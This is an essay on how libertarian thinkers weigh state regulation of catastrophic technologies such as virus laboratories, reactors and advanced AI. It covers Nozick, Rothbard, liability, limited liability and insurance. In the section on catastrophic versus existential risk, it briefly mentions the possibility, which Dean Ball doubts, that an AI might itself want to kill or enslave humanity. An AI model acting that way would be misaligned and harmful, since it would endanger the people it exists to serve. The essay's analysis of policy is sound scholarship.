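# Libertarians and the Regulation of Catastrophic Technology

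## What small-government thinkers believe, and why catastrophic technology tests it

Libertarianism is a family of political views united by the belief that state coercion is rarely justified. Libertarians would end most of what modern governments do, or hand it to private people. Almost all of them also believe that force is justified in defence against force. These two beliefs can conflict over technologies that could kill very large numbers of people, such as nuclear reactors, laboratory-altered viruses and perhaps advanced artificial intelligence. A safety law for such a technology coerces people who have not yet hurt anyone, but without the law, a mistake by those people might kill thousands who never agreed to the risk. Libertarians have long disagreed about which belief should take priority.

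### How much state

Part of the disagreement comes from how much government each thinker accepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* puts anarcho-capitalists, who want no government, at one end. They would leave even protection against violence to private firms competing for customers. Defenders of the minimal state want a government that only protects people against force, theft, fraud and breach of contract. The philosopher Robert Nozick and the novelist Ayn Rand allowed it police, courts and an army, but no drug laws, conscription, poor relief or public roads. Classical liberals share the confidence in markets but let the state do somewhat more, including providing some public goods, and some of them also accept limited tax-funded welfare.

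In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) set out what a classical liberal would and would not have government do. He wanted government to keep order, define property, enforce contracts, promote competition, supply a monetary framework and help to protect children and the insane. "The consistent liberal is not an anarchist," he wrote. He then listed fourteen things American governments did that he could not justify, including rent control, peacetime conscription, national parks and occupational licensing. Licensing is also the standard way to control a dangerous industry.

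Anarchist theory gives people substantial rights against a reckless neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* attributes to libertarians a "moral parity thesis", which holds that officials have the same rights and duties as everyone else, and no others. If a private person may stop an attacker, a policeman may too, for the same reason. Libertarians commonly ground that right in self-ownership, the idea that people own their bodies much as they own their possessions. This ownership includes a right to compensation after a violation and a right to restrain someone who is about to commit one. So an anarchist can agree that somebody may forcibly stop a man who is about to poison a town, but denies that the state may claim this job for itself alone and tax people to pay for it.

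Nozick used risk to justify a minimal state. He imagined private protection agencies competing for clients until one dominated a territory. That agency then forbids rivals to enforce rights through procedures it considers too risky for its clients, and in return it protects the people affected by the ban. Nozick argued that a government could arise this way without violating anyone's rights. His argument is controversial among libertarians, but it is the best-known defence of the minimal state, and it already includes a ban on a dangerous activity.

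### Two objections to coercion

Libertarians also differ in why they object to coercion, and this matters more for safety law than the size of the state they prefer.

Rights-based libertarians believe that coercing a peaceful person is wrong in itself. Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do to another person, whatever good might result, because overriding them uses one person as a means for others. Consequentialist libertarians oppose government intervention because they think it usually does more harm than good. They argue that it creates harmful incentives, as when minimum wages price unskilled workers out of jobs and drug prohibition leads to violent black markets. They also draw on public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue re-election and bigger budgets much as firms pursue profit. Hayek added that no central authority can gather the scattered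 knowledge it would need to plan well. Many libertarians hold both objections.

Each objection needs a different answer. Suppose a government proposes to license laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. To persuade a rights-based libertarian, the proposal's defenders must show that unlicensed work already wrongs the people it endangers, so that requiring a licence counts as defending them. Showing that the law would save lives on balance would not answer the objection, which doesn't depend on totals. The philosopher Richard Arneson complained that absolute self-ownership forbids even small violations that would do great good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapting a line from David Hume, says that on this reading nobody may scratch another person's finger to prevent the destruction of the whole world. Few libertarians are content with that result. They usually avoid it by treating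 rights as less than absolute, but this requires an account of how much force rights have.

The consequentialist instead asks whether a law, as real legislators would write it and real officials would enforce it, would leave people better off than no law. The consequentialist objection to regulation is a generalisation from experience, so it can fail in a particular case. *Who is advocating for regulations?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies this point to artificial intelligence. Regulation tends to slow technical progress, which libertarians normally consider a drawback, but someone who believes that a particular line of progress is likely to kill everyone would consider slowing it a benefit.

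The same essay credits a reader named Drake Thomas with a counterexample to this argument for regulation. In it, a person thinks that, without government, AI has a 90 per cent chance of destroying humanity and a 10 per cent chance of turning out very well. With government involved, the chance of destruction falls to 80 per cent, but in three quarters of the surviving cases the state uses its control of the technology to impose a dictatorship. The chance of a good outcome therefore falls from 10 per cent to 5 (a quarter of 20). This person should oppose the regulation while agreeing that it makes extinction less likely. The figures are invented, but the example shows that a consequentialist who accepts the danger still has to estimate what the state will do with its new power.

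### Harm, neighbours and defence

Small-government thinkers accept some interventions, usually on the grounds of harm to others, costs that nobody can charge for, or common defence.

The ground of harm goes back to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may compel an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and his own good is not a sufficient reason. The principle also covers risk. Mill wrote that conduct leaves "the province of liberty" when it brings definite damage or "a definite risk of damage" to another individual or to the public. Much depends on what counts as "definite", and people still dispute how large a risk must be before it wrongs anyone. Mill also thought that some harms do not justify a law. The winner of a competitive examination, for example, hurts the losers, and society rightly does nothing about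 it.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. For example, a driver who backs into a parked car must pay for the repair. Prior regulation means rules, licences or tests that apply before any harm occurs, such as a driving test. Libertarians generally prefer liability to prior regulation because it burdens only people who have harmed someone.

Mill saw the attraction of that preference but still left room for prevention. He thought that guarding against crimes and accidents was an undisputed function of government, but more open to abuse than punishment, because almost anything a free person does can be made to look like a step towards some offence. He used the sale of poisons as an example. If people used poison only for murder, the state could ban it. Since poisons also have useful purposes, he proposed a warning label and a register in which the seller records the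 buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejected a rule that every buyer must bring a doctor's certificate, because it would make honest purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. One of the tradition's founders therefore accepted moderate regulation in advance. But his scheme suits poison because a misused bottle kills only a few people and the register helps the police find the culprit afterwards, which is not true of every dangerous technology.

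The second ground is economic. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not agree to the activity causing it, as when smoke from a bonfire ruins the washing next door. Friedman called these "neighborhood effects" and limited the term to cases where it is not feasible to charge or compensate the people concerned. Someone who pollutes a stream forces people downstream to exchange good water for bad. They might have agreed to this for a price, but individually they can neither refuse the exchange nor make the polluter pay.

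Many libertarians answer that better property rights would solve the problem without a regulator. Their standard illustration is a pasture open to two herders, each deciding whether to add an animal. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each gains 3 if both hold back and 1 if both add. If only one adds, he gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Each herder does better by adding an animal whatever the other does, so both add, and they end with a total of 2 instead of 6. If the field is divided between them, each suffers the damage from his own overgrazing. The argument is strong for pasture because the damage stays on the owner's land, but a radioactive plume or an escaped virus would spread beyond it.

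Friedman distrusted the concept he had defined because people had used it to rationalise almost every conceivable intervention. He argued that officials find it as hard as anyone else to measure effects on third parties, so their remedies create new uncompensated effects. He recommended drawing up a balance sheet for each proposal that always counted the threat to freedom heavily against it, and more heavily the larger the existing government. Two classical liberals could therefore agree on how dangerous a technology is and still disagree about whether to regulate it, because one thinks the state is already too large.

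The third ground is national defence. It is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay, as a street lamp does. Friedman observed that citizens of one country cannot buy different amounts of defence, so they have to vote and then conform. Mill likewise thought that society may make each person bear their share of the labours and sacrifices of common defence. Anarchists reply that voluntary arrangements can supply public goods too, and that wanting to protect people gives nobody the right to force them to pay.

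The American policy writer Dean Ball (2026), in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, thinks the case for state defence against an army extends to defence against an accident or a terrorist with a new tool. He says he opposes almost all regulation of AI, but he makes an exception for catastrophic misuse, partly because national defence is a central reason for having a state at all. The extension is plausible, but a public-goods argument shows only why taxpayers might have to fund disease surveillance or a stock of vaccines. To justify forbidding a laboratory to do an experiment, one also needs an argument that the experiment endangers others, which is Mill's test for restricting liberty.

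### What a catastrophe takes away

These grounds would not trouble a libertarian much if the ordinary remedies for dangerous conduct always worked. In a shorter essay, also called *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman described the remedies that markets provide. Customers are protected from a seller by the presence of other sellers, and workers from an employer by the presence of other employers. Courts can also compensate people who are harmed, and people learn from experience.

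Libertarians' confidence that society can do without prior regulation rests mostly on lawsuits and competition correcting mistakes after they cause harm. If an electric heater with a faulty switch burns down a house, the owner sues, the manufacturer pays and redesigns the switch, and shoppers who read about the fire buy another brand. No official has to foresee the fault. This process works only if the victims survive, whoever is responsible can pay, and people can correct the error.

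The simplest requirement is that claimants and courts survive. When one person dies in an accident, relatives can sue in court. If an accident kills most of a region, there may be few claimants left and no working court. Exit and competition do not solve this problem, because the people in danger may not be customers. Someone who lives downwind of a reactor has no contract with its operator to cancel, and may not know of the danger in time to move.

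Ball's essay gives the example of a criminal who uses a model made by the AI company Anthropic in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put the company's value at $800 billion. Even if a court could seize all of that for the victims, they would recover 16 cents on the dollar. A firm also has little reason to spend money on making a disaster less severe if the disaster would bankrupt it anyway. Economists call this weak incentive for care the judgment-proof problem.

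Correction fails when the first serious error is too large or cannot be undone. Once a virus is spreading from person to person, nobody can recall it the way a manufacturer recalls a heater. Survivors may still learn from it, but only after terrible harm.

A disaster may violate only some of the three assumptions. A reactor accident might bankrupt its operator but still teach other operators a lesson, in which case the remaining problem is paying for the damage. A pathogen that kills a large part of humanity would leave neither a solvent defendant nor much chance to apply the lesson. As more of the assumptions fail, the case for waiting until harm has occurred weakens and prior regulation becomes more attractive, though Mill considered that kind of power the most open to abuse. The state may still use the power badly. Friedman's warning about officials applies to a virus as much as to a polluted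 stream, and a regulator's error can also be large and hard to reverse.

A catastrophic risk is a chance of death or damage on a scale that no firm or insurer could compensate. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Every existential risk is catastrophic, but most catastrophes would leave survivors who could punish the guilty, rebuild, and repeal the bad laws passed in the panic. Ball instead distinguishes the two by cause. He uses "catastrophic" for damage that people do with AI and "existential" for the possibility that an AI might itself want to kill or enslave humanity. He accepts the first danger but doubts the second. Under the definitions based on scale, a plague that someone released on purpose could be existential, and an accident caused by a machine acting alone could fall well short of that.

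The definition of existential risk includes permanent losses of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be such a loss, so a libertarian who takes existential risk seriously has to count the state among its possible sources.

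## When does imposing a risk violate someone's rights?

Rights-based libertarians usually start from the non-aggression principle, the rule that people may use force only against those who have started or threatened force. This clearly permits force against a man who shoots his neighbour, but it is unclear whether it permits force against a man who only might. A laboratory that stores dangerous viruses hurts nobody on most days, so the rights-based case for licensing it depends on whether the risk alone wrongs the people who live nearby.

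### All or nothing

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman uses a beam of light to show how hard it is to say when an intrusion violates property rights. If he fires a powerful laser at your front door, he clearly violates your rights. If he turns the power down until the beam is as weak as a flashlight's, he still sends light onto your property without your consent. An absolute right to control one's land would forbid both, and then nobody could switch on a lamp that a neighbour can see. Almost everyone wants to forbid the laser and allow the flashlight, but the idea of ownership doesn't determine how bright the beam must be before it violates your rights.

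Friedman found the same problem with probability. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and points it at your head. You may knock the gun away without waiting to learn whether the chamber is empty. But the revolver could have a thousand chambers, or a million. An aircraft taking off also has a tiny chance of crashing into your house, and few people think this entitles you to stop it by force.

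The philosopher Peter Railton argued in "Locke, Stock, and Peril" (1985) that natural property rights in the tradition of John Locke restrict industry far more than their defenders suppose. Smoke and risk cross other people's boundaries without their consent, so a strict reading of these rights would forbid much ordinary production. A defender could allow crossings whose benefits are large enough, but would then have to weigh benefits, which rights were supposed to make unnecessary.

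Matt Zwolinski, a libertarian philosopher, concluded that the non-aggression principle must either permit all risks or forbid all of them. If a risky act is not aggression until it hurts someone, every risk is permissible. If it is aggression from the start, even driving to work is forbidden. Most people judge a risk by its size, the value of the activity and whether a safer method exists, but under the principle none of these factors matters.

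Some libertarians respond by making rights less absolute. The philosopher Roderick Long, who defends the absolutist view in Cato Unbound's *Bleeding Heart Absolutist Strikes Back* (2012), reports that Zwolinski and his co-author John Tomasi advise against letting property rights override every competing consideration. *The Poverty of Natural Rights Libertarianism*, an essay on the website Libertarianism.org, argues that natural rights supply the basic principles of a free legal order but leave many practical questions open, including what counts as a nuisance and what standard of liability courts should use. If that is right, a legislator can conclude from a theory of rights that some risks are wrongs and still not know which ones.

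### Nozick's middle course

The most thorough attempt to find a middle course is chapter 4 of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick pictured each person as surrounded by a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He asked why a society should ever forbid a crossing if the person responsible fully compensates the victim afterwards, leaving the victim no worse off than if it had never happened. He also asked why a society should ever permit a crossing that the victim has not agreed to.

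One reason to forbid some boundary crossings, rather than only require compensation for them, is that the people responsible are not always caught. Suppose a thief has a one in four chance of being caught. He gains $1,000 if he gets away and pays $2,000 in compensation and other costs if he is caught. His expected gain is $750 and his expected cost is $500, so a duty to pay will not deter him.

Another reason is fairness. A factory owner might be willing to pay up to $500 to dump waste in a field whose owner would accept $100. If the two had to bargain, they would settle somewhere between these figures. If the factory may dump first and pay full compensation later, it pays $100 and keeps the whole benefit of the deal.

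Nozick argued that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts that cause fear altogether, even if the victims would be compensated, because many people will be afraid but never attacked, and nobody pays them. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might call that person lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises $2,000 if it happens, he will spend the month afraid. Not every infringement of rights has this effect. Someone who expects a stranger to borrow his car and pay him fully for the inconvenience need not be afraid.

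He also thought that banning every crossing without consent would go too far. Under such a ban, even careful people could never be sure of escaping punishment for an accident. Often nobody can ask for consent beforehand, because the victim is unreachable or nobody knows who the victim will be. A railway company knows that its trains will probably kill someone eventually, but it cannot find that person beforehand and negotiate.

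Risky acts are even harder to judge, because most of them end up crossing nobody's boundary. Nozick considered a cutoff based on expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size), but he noted that in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a guaranteed loss of one cent is enough for a violation, and we assume a life is worth $10 million, then any act with more than a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone violates that person's rights. That would rule out a lot of driving. Nozick saw no principled way to draw the line within that tradition, and said that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory that avoided the problem.

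If no line separates the risks that violate rights from those that don't, a society has three options. It can ban the risky act, allow it if the actor pays anyone who is hurt, or allow it if he pays everyone he endangers. Nozick thought the last might be the fairest but expected the cost of arranging the payments to be enormous. He also discussed a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would willingly let each other impose normal risks of death, since each gains the same freedom in return. Nozick worried that a child who dies from such a risk has received no comparable benefit. The exchange looks even worse for a virus laboratory than for driving, because drivers endanger other drivers, while hardly anyone who lives near a laboratory will ever run one.

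Nozick considers people who can't pay for the harm they might do and have no insurance, such as an epileptic who wants to drive. The epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a ban would seriously disadvantage him in a society built around cars. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, others may forbid a risky act but must then make up for the disadvantage they impose, for instance by paying towards the epileptic's taxis. If the extra safety is worth less to them than the compensation, they will not be willing to pay it, and he keeps driving.

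Nozick's principle of compensation does not require compensation for everyone who is forbidden to do something dangerous. Nobody has to pay a man to give up playing Russian roulette on his neighbours, or a manufacturer to replace an unusually dangerous process with a safer one. Nozick first distinguished these cases from a ban on driving by saying that nearly everyone drives, while these activities are unusual. But almost any act is ordinary if described broadly enough. Using a dangerous manufacturing process, for example, is also a way of earning a living. He therefore asked whether a ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. Losing one's most profitable option doesn't count as a disadvantage, though losing one's only possible livelihood might.

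On this reasoning, neighbours could forbid a company's most dangerous virus experiments without paying for its lost profits, if the danger was serious enough to justify a ban. A specialist who could do no other work might have a claim to compensation. Nozick admitted that he had left the details of the principle "somewhat fuzzy."

Nozick's critics object mainly to the step before compensation, his claim that risk or fear can justify force. Murray Rothbard, the economist who did most to develop anarcho-capitalism, replied in 1977 that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit." The Stanford philosopher Jared Warren (2026) takes up that criticism in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, pointing out that Nozick's dominant protection agency must be able to suppress methods of private justice that it doesn't know to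 be safe, as well as those it knows to be dangerous. Applied to technology, the same permission would let a regulator ban a new process until its inventor proved it harmless. In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Rabinowitz (1978) also called Nozick's solution for risky but non-aggressive acts "radically mistaken."

Fear is also a poor guide to catastrophic technology because it may not match the danger. A whole county may fear a well-run reactor, while nobody fears a secret experiment that could start a pandemic. Nozick partly answered this objection by arguing that others may stop someone who uses a very unreliable procedure even if he uses it only once in ten years, too seldom to cause general alarm. That judgement is sensible, but it depends on the size of the danger, so it again raises the question of how large a danger must be before others may intervene.

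### Rothbard's overt act

In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard argued that a threat justifies force only if it is "palpable, immediate, and direct" and someone has begun to carry it out through an overt act. A robber who pulls a gun and demands a wallet meets this test before he fires, but someone whose conduct only makes a crime more likely does not. Rothbard cited the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s, whose supporters had argued that drinking led unspecified people to commit crimes. He thought that if this reasoning counted as self-defence, almost any tyranny would too.

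Rothbard's test is well suited to deliberate attacks, in which the attacker usually does something recognisable before anyone dies. It also protects people from officials who claim to foresee crimes. It is less suited to accidents. A technician who handles a virus carelessly threatens nobody and has no victim in mind, and the first palpable event may be the infection of a stranger a week later. By then, the force that Rothbard would allow may come too late to help.

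Walter Block, an economist who follows Rothbard, accepts this consequence. He holds that an aircraft flying over a house does not violate the non-aggression principle and that libertarian law would permit the risks of nuclear power. Another libertarian, replying to Zwolinski, similarly argued that pointing a pistol at someone is aggression even if it never goes off, but that the chance of an accident is not, and that a householder who fears falling aircraft can move, since he does not own the sky above him. Someone who lives under a flight path can at least move, but moving would not protect him from a pandemic, which can reach every place he might go.

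Rothbard was less tolerant of the most destructive weapons. In his 1963 essay *War, Peace, and the State*, he noted that a bow and arrow can be used for aggression but can also be aimed at aggressors alone. A nuclear weapon cannot, because its blast will kill innocent people wherever it lands, except in the improbable case that only criminals inhabit a large territory. He concluded that using or threatening to use such a weapon is a crime that nothing can justify.

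The argument rests on the rule that defensive violence may be used only against the individual criminal. In *War, Peace, and the State*, Rothbard imagines that Jones kills bystanders while defending himself, and says Jones is really acting on the slogan "Give me liberty or give them death." Rothbard rejected the reply that modern weapons, among which he included germ warfare, differ from older ones only in degree. Other supporters of the free market disagree with him about war. According to the Mises Institute's *The Justice and Prudence of War* (2006), Leonard Peikoff defended using nuclear weapons on civilian targets, while Robert LeFevre rejected all violence, even in self-defence.

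Rothbard's view of nuclear weapons depends on what the weapon would do if it worked as designed. The same test explains how Block can allow private individuals to own a bazooka, whose user can confine the damage to an attacker, but not a nuclear bomb. It also explains how he can accept nuclear power, since a reactor that works properly kills nobody. The test covers a virus that someone builds to kill, so a libertarian could treat a threat to release it as a crime. It does not cover a virus that researchers alter in order to design a vaccine, even if that virus is equally contagious and its accidental escape would kill as many people as a deliberate release.

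Rothbard's followers can still punish careless people after the fact, and a Mises Institute essay defending the overt-act test stresses that he never treated every "mere threat" as an invasion. For most activities, the risk of waiting for an overt act may be worth accepting to keep officials away from people who have done no harm. That risk is much greater when the first overt event could be a catastrophe.

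### When permitted risks add up

Many people would accept a compromise between Rothbard's position and a total ban. The law could set a small limit on the risk that any one actor may impose on any one person, and leave everyone below the limit alone. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. If ten thousand operators each impose a risk of 0.9 in a million on every resident of the same town, all of them comply.

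If the risks are independent, a resident's chance of surviving all of them for a year is 0.9999991 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.991. The annual chance of death is therefore about 0.9 per cent, roughly 9,000 times the limit for a single operator. In a town of 100,000 people, about 900 would die each year. Even though nobody had broken the rule, a resident who lived there for 77 years would have only an even chance of surviving these risks.

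Limiting each actor's risk does not cap the total, which also depends on the number of actors. To keep the combined risk at one in a million, the law would have to limit each of the 10,000 operators to one in ten billion, and tighten that limit whenever another operator arrived. With ten operators, the original rule would leave a combined risk of nine in a million. The problem is therefore less serious for nuclear reactors, which are few and expensive, than for a dangerous technique that thousands of people can afford.

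Nozick had noticed this difficulty. A single act may be so unlikely to hurt anyone that it causes no fear, while many such acts together may be dangerous enough to justify a ban. Banning all of them would be needlessly strict, since some could continue safely, but somebody has to decide which ones. A society might allow mining and railways because they are valuable and forbid an equally risky game because it is not, but Nozick doubted that anyone in a world without government would be entitled to make that choice.

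Nozick's doubt followed from his view that groups have no rights beyond those their members already hold. If no individual may tell the 10,000th operator to stop while the other 9,999 carry on, a protection agency acting for individuals may not do so either. The operators could agree to divide up a safe total amount of risk, perhaps by distributing permits at random and letting people sell them. But each would do better by staying out of the agreement and letting the others cut back. Nozick called a scheme for selling a fixed quantity of pollution rights "elegant," but noted that a central authority still has to choose the quantity.

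This is a serious problem for any theory that judges acts one at a time. Under Rothbard's test, none of the 10,000 operators does wrong, while under a strict property right of the kind Railton described, all of them do. The town's residents have good reason to want something in between. A shared limit would provide it, but would require an authority with a power that no private person has. Classical liberals can accept such an authority as they accept other public goods, but anarchists have to hope that custom or contract will produce one.

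### Asteroids and other threats that nobody makes

Unlike the dangers in these cases, an asteroid strike is one that nobody creates. In *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (2011), a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Sasha Volokh thought that the American Constitution allows Congress to tax people to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth, but that doing so may be morally wrong. In his view, taxation violates people's rights, and the state may do that only to prevent greater violations, as it does when it pays for police, courts and an army. He considered that an asteroid, like lightning or a falling tree, violates nobody's rights.

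Volokh allowed one exception. If news of the asteroid would cause widespread looting, the state could tax people to stop the asteroid and so prevent the looting. This justification would not apply if the public didn't know about the asteroid. The economist Bryan Caplan had put the asteroid case to Volokh to show that his theory led to an absurd result. Volokh wrote that he might accept the result anyway, though it made him uncomfortable and he remained open to persuasion.

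The post started a quarrel among bloggers. TaxProf Blog listed nine replies, four of them by the economist Brad DeLong, who called the argument proof that American libertarians were "completely insane." John Q (2011), in *The Onion meets Poe's Law*, recalled a satirical news item in which Republicans opposed asteroid defence because it would weaken people's incentive to protect themselves. He wrote that he had suspected a joke until he found the real argument on a serious law blog.

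The economist Robert Murphy defended Volokh's reasoning in the Mises Institute's *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse*, but went further by rejecting taxation even for police. He compared the asteroid tax to killing a healthy person so that his organs could save three others. The killing violates rights, even though death from heart disease does not. He also asked those who thought survival must override every right to imagine Martians threatening to destroy the Earth unless humans torture 1,000 infants to death. He argued that anyone who hesitates to comply already accepts that rights can matter even when the whole world is at stake.

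The Martian case shows that some acts may be too terrible to justify by their results. But a tax is a much smaller imposition than torture, and one can believe that both violate rights while finding the tax easier to justify. Murphy notes that David Friedman deals with such cases by admitting that the act violates rights and hoping that people will do it anyway.

Murphy also argued that no tax was needed. People could pledge $100 each to whichever company stopped the asteroid, payable once 95 per cent of a named panel of astronomers and physicists agreed that the danger had passed. If 100 million people signed, the prize would be $10 billion, and investors would finance the most promising attempts. He admitted that success was not guaranteed. Another essay from the Mises Institute went further, arguing that government should stay out entirely because its grants would draw scientists towards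 whatever method officials favoured.

The pledge scheme depends on a visible threat and enough time to organise. The Richmond Fed reports that an asteroid about 20 metres across surprised astronomers when it exploded over Russia in 2013, damaging thousands of buildings and injuring as many as 1,500 people. Someone would have had to pay for telescopes long before a particular asteroid frightened people into contributing. A participant on a mailing list for technological optimists suggested that private insurers could supply the incentive. Sullivan (2011), in *libertarian (asteroid) defense*, asked who would be left to pay or receive the money after the end of the world.

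Volokh's conclusion doesn't carry over easily to dangerous technology. Nobody launches an asteroid, so the state can coerce only taxpayers who did nothing to cause the danger, but when a laboratory might release a virus, the state can coerce the people creating the danger. Suppose a natural virus and an escaped one would each kill a million people. On Volokh's view, taxing everyone to develop a vaccine against the natural virus needs a special justification. Restraining the laboratory doesn't, as long as its work counts as a violation of rights, and in that case Volokh's principle would also permit a tax to pay for inspectors.

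Nozick held that the force a person may use in self-defence depends on the harm that threatens him. He may use force even against someone who isn't responsible for the danger, and somewhat more against someone who is. Others could therefore be entitled to stop a careful researcher who sincerely believes that her experiment is safe. Rothbard would reply that she has committed no overt act against anyone, so her neighbours have no right to use force against her until the virus escapes.

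## Why lawsuits and insurance fail when the damage exceeds what anyone can pay

Rothbard would not let anyone stop the careful researcher before her virus escaped, but he would let her victims make her pay for the harm afterwards. Knowing this gives her a reason to be careful beforehand. This incentive works well for most dangerous products, but it weakens once the possible damage exceeds the wealth of whoever might cause it.

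### The case for making people pay afterwards

Under a liability rule, a factory owner pays for the explosions that happen and has to find the cheapest way of preventing them himself. He may know that a valve is worn or that the night shift is badly trained, while an inspector who visits twice a year may not. This is Hayek's knowledge problem applied to safety. Liability also costs little to run when people are careful, because courts act only when a victim sues, whereas a licensing office has to examine everyone.

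In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson makes a similar case for leaving new technology to the common law, the general rules that judges build case by case. He describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to chatbots, in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then legislate. He argues that the resulting statutes favour large incumbents and go out of date because agencies find it slow and legally risky to revise their rules. One of his examples is a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users' ages. The small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson thinks new law should be rare, modest and general, since the existing law of fraud, contract and injury already covers most of the wrongs people can do with a new technology.

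The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better:

- **Knowledge.** Liability has the advantage if the people running an activity understand its dangers better than an official would.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation has the advantage if those people could cause more harm than they can pay for.
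- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation also has the advantage if they might escape a suit, for example because the harm appears years later or nobody can trace its cause.
- **Administrative cost.** This usually favours liability, since courts deal only with the accidents that happen.

For a faulty ladder, all four conditions favour liability. The manufacturer knows the product, can afford to compensate a customer who falls, and is easy to identify. The case for liability is weaker for a virus laboratory. Its staff probably still know more than an inspector, but a pandemic would cost far more than the laboratory owns, and investigators might never prove where it began. Dickinson's arguments are mostly about what lawmakers know and whose interests they serve, so even if they are all correct, the laboratory would still be unable to pay.

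In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators set imperfect standards because they lack knowledge, while liability gives imperfect incentives because some injurers escape suit or can't pay in full.

### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

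Shavell returned to the question of payment in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), arguing that people who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care, engage in dangerous activities too readily, and buy too little insurance. A driver with $10,000 in assets gains little from insuring against a $1 million accident, because nearly all the coverage would benefit his victims.

The same reasoning applies to very large companies. Dean Ball's *Before Leviathan Wakes* gives the example of an $800 billion company and a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, as he discloses in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.) Ball did not say how likely such an attack was, but suppose the chance is 1 per cent and the company could remove the danger by spending $20 billion.

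| | Everyone together | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack happens | $5 trillion | $800 billion |
| Expected loss at 1 per cent | $50 billion | $8 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Gain from taking it | $30 billion | –$12 billion |

Society should want the precaution, which prevents $50 billion of expected harm for $20 billion. The company would spend $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $8 billion, so it declines. Its directors could agree with their critics about the size of the danger and still decline, because $42 billion of the expected harm falls on other people.

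A safeguard that only halved the harm, to $2.5 trillion, would be worth $25 billion to society but nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way. The company's incentive to prevent harm also shrinks if victims might lose in court. If they had only an even chance of proving the model was responsible, the company's expected loss would fall to $4 billion.

Ball's figure for the company, Anthropic, soon became out of date. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sold shares to the public, and an essay on the progressive website Common Dreams cited a report of nearly $2 trillion. At $1.4 trillion, the company's expected loss would be $14 billion, still too little to justify a $20 billion precaution. At $2 trillion, the expected loss would equal the precaution's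 cost. A more valuable company therefore has more reason to be careful, but its share price depends on investors' hopes, and much of that value might disappear on the day of the disaster, before any court could seize it.

### Limited liability

Limited liability makes the problem worse, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If an $800 billion company does $5 trillion of damage, its owners lose their shares but keep their houses, savings and other investments. Suppose those other assets are worth $3 trillion. If the victims could claim them too, the owners' expected loss at a 1 per cent risk would rise from $8 billion to $38 billion, and they would want the company to spend the $20 billion.

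Nate Soares, an AI researcher who posts on LessWrong as So8res, calls limited liability a subsidy for risk. The Common Dreams essay calls it a privilege the state grants on the assumption that companies will insure against the harm they do, obey safety rules or otherwise compensate people. The essay argues that this assumption fails in a catastrophe.

A libertarian can defend limited liability towards a bank, which knows the terms when it lends and can charge more interest. That defence does not cover strangers the company injures, since they never agreed to limit their claims. Abolishing the limit for injuries to strangers would therefore be consistent with libertarian principles. But it would make owning shares risky for ordinary savers, and people who own $3.8 trillion still could not pay $5 trillion in damages.

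The Common Dreams essay concludes that only regulation before the fact can work. It calls for Congress to license the developers of the most capable AI systems, require independent testing before release, create a legal power to halt development, and set up insurance and compensation funds. It also suggests that Congress consider making executives personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they certify a model as safe without due care, and barring the company and its insurers from paying on their behalf. The threat of prison may deter an executive whose company is already sure to go bankrupt. But an executive can serve only one sentence, so the punishment, like the company's, reaches its limit while the damage can still grow much larger.

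### Compulsory insurance

If a company can't pay for the harm it might cause, the law could require it to find an insurer who can. Soares illustrates how this works for ordinary risks with a hundred people who each have $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage. None of them could pay alone, but if each contributes $100,000, the fund holds $10 million, enough for the one accident they should expect. A good insurer would also charge careless members more, doing some of a regulator's work with its own money at stake.

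In Ball's example, a fair premium for a 1 per cent chance of $5 trillion in damage would be $50 billion. If the insurer waived it for a company that took the precaution, the company would spend $20 billion on the precaution rather than $50 billion on the premium.

This works only if the insurer can pay $5 trillion. An insurer with $500 billion would be judgment-proof too. It could lose only that amount, so it could sell the policy for little more than $5 billion, and the company would buy the cheap policy and skip the precaution. Pooling the risk doesn't help much either, because there are only a handful of leading AI companies and the same discovery might endanger several at once. Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes to base a premium on. They commonly exclude war and nuclear accidents from ordinary policies for similar reasons.

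A legislature could require less insurance than the worst case would need, as the US Congress did for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act. The insurer would have a reason to prevent accidents up to that amount, but nobody would have bought protection against larger ones.

### Making companies pay for near misses

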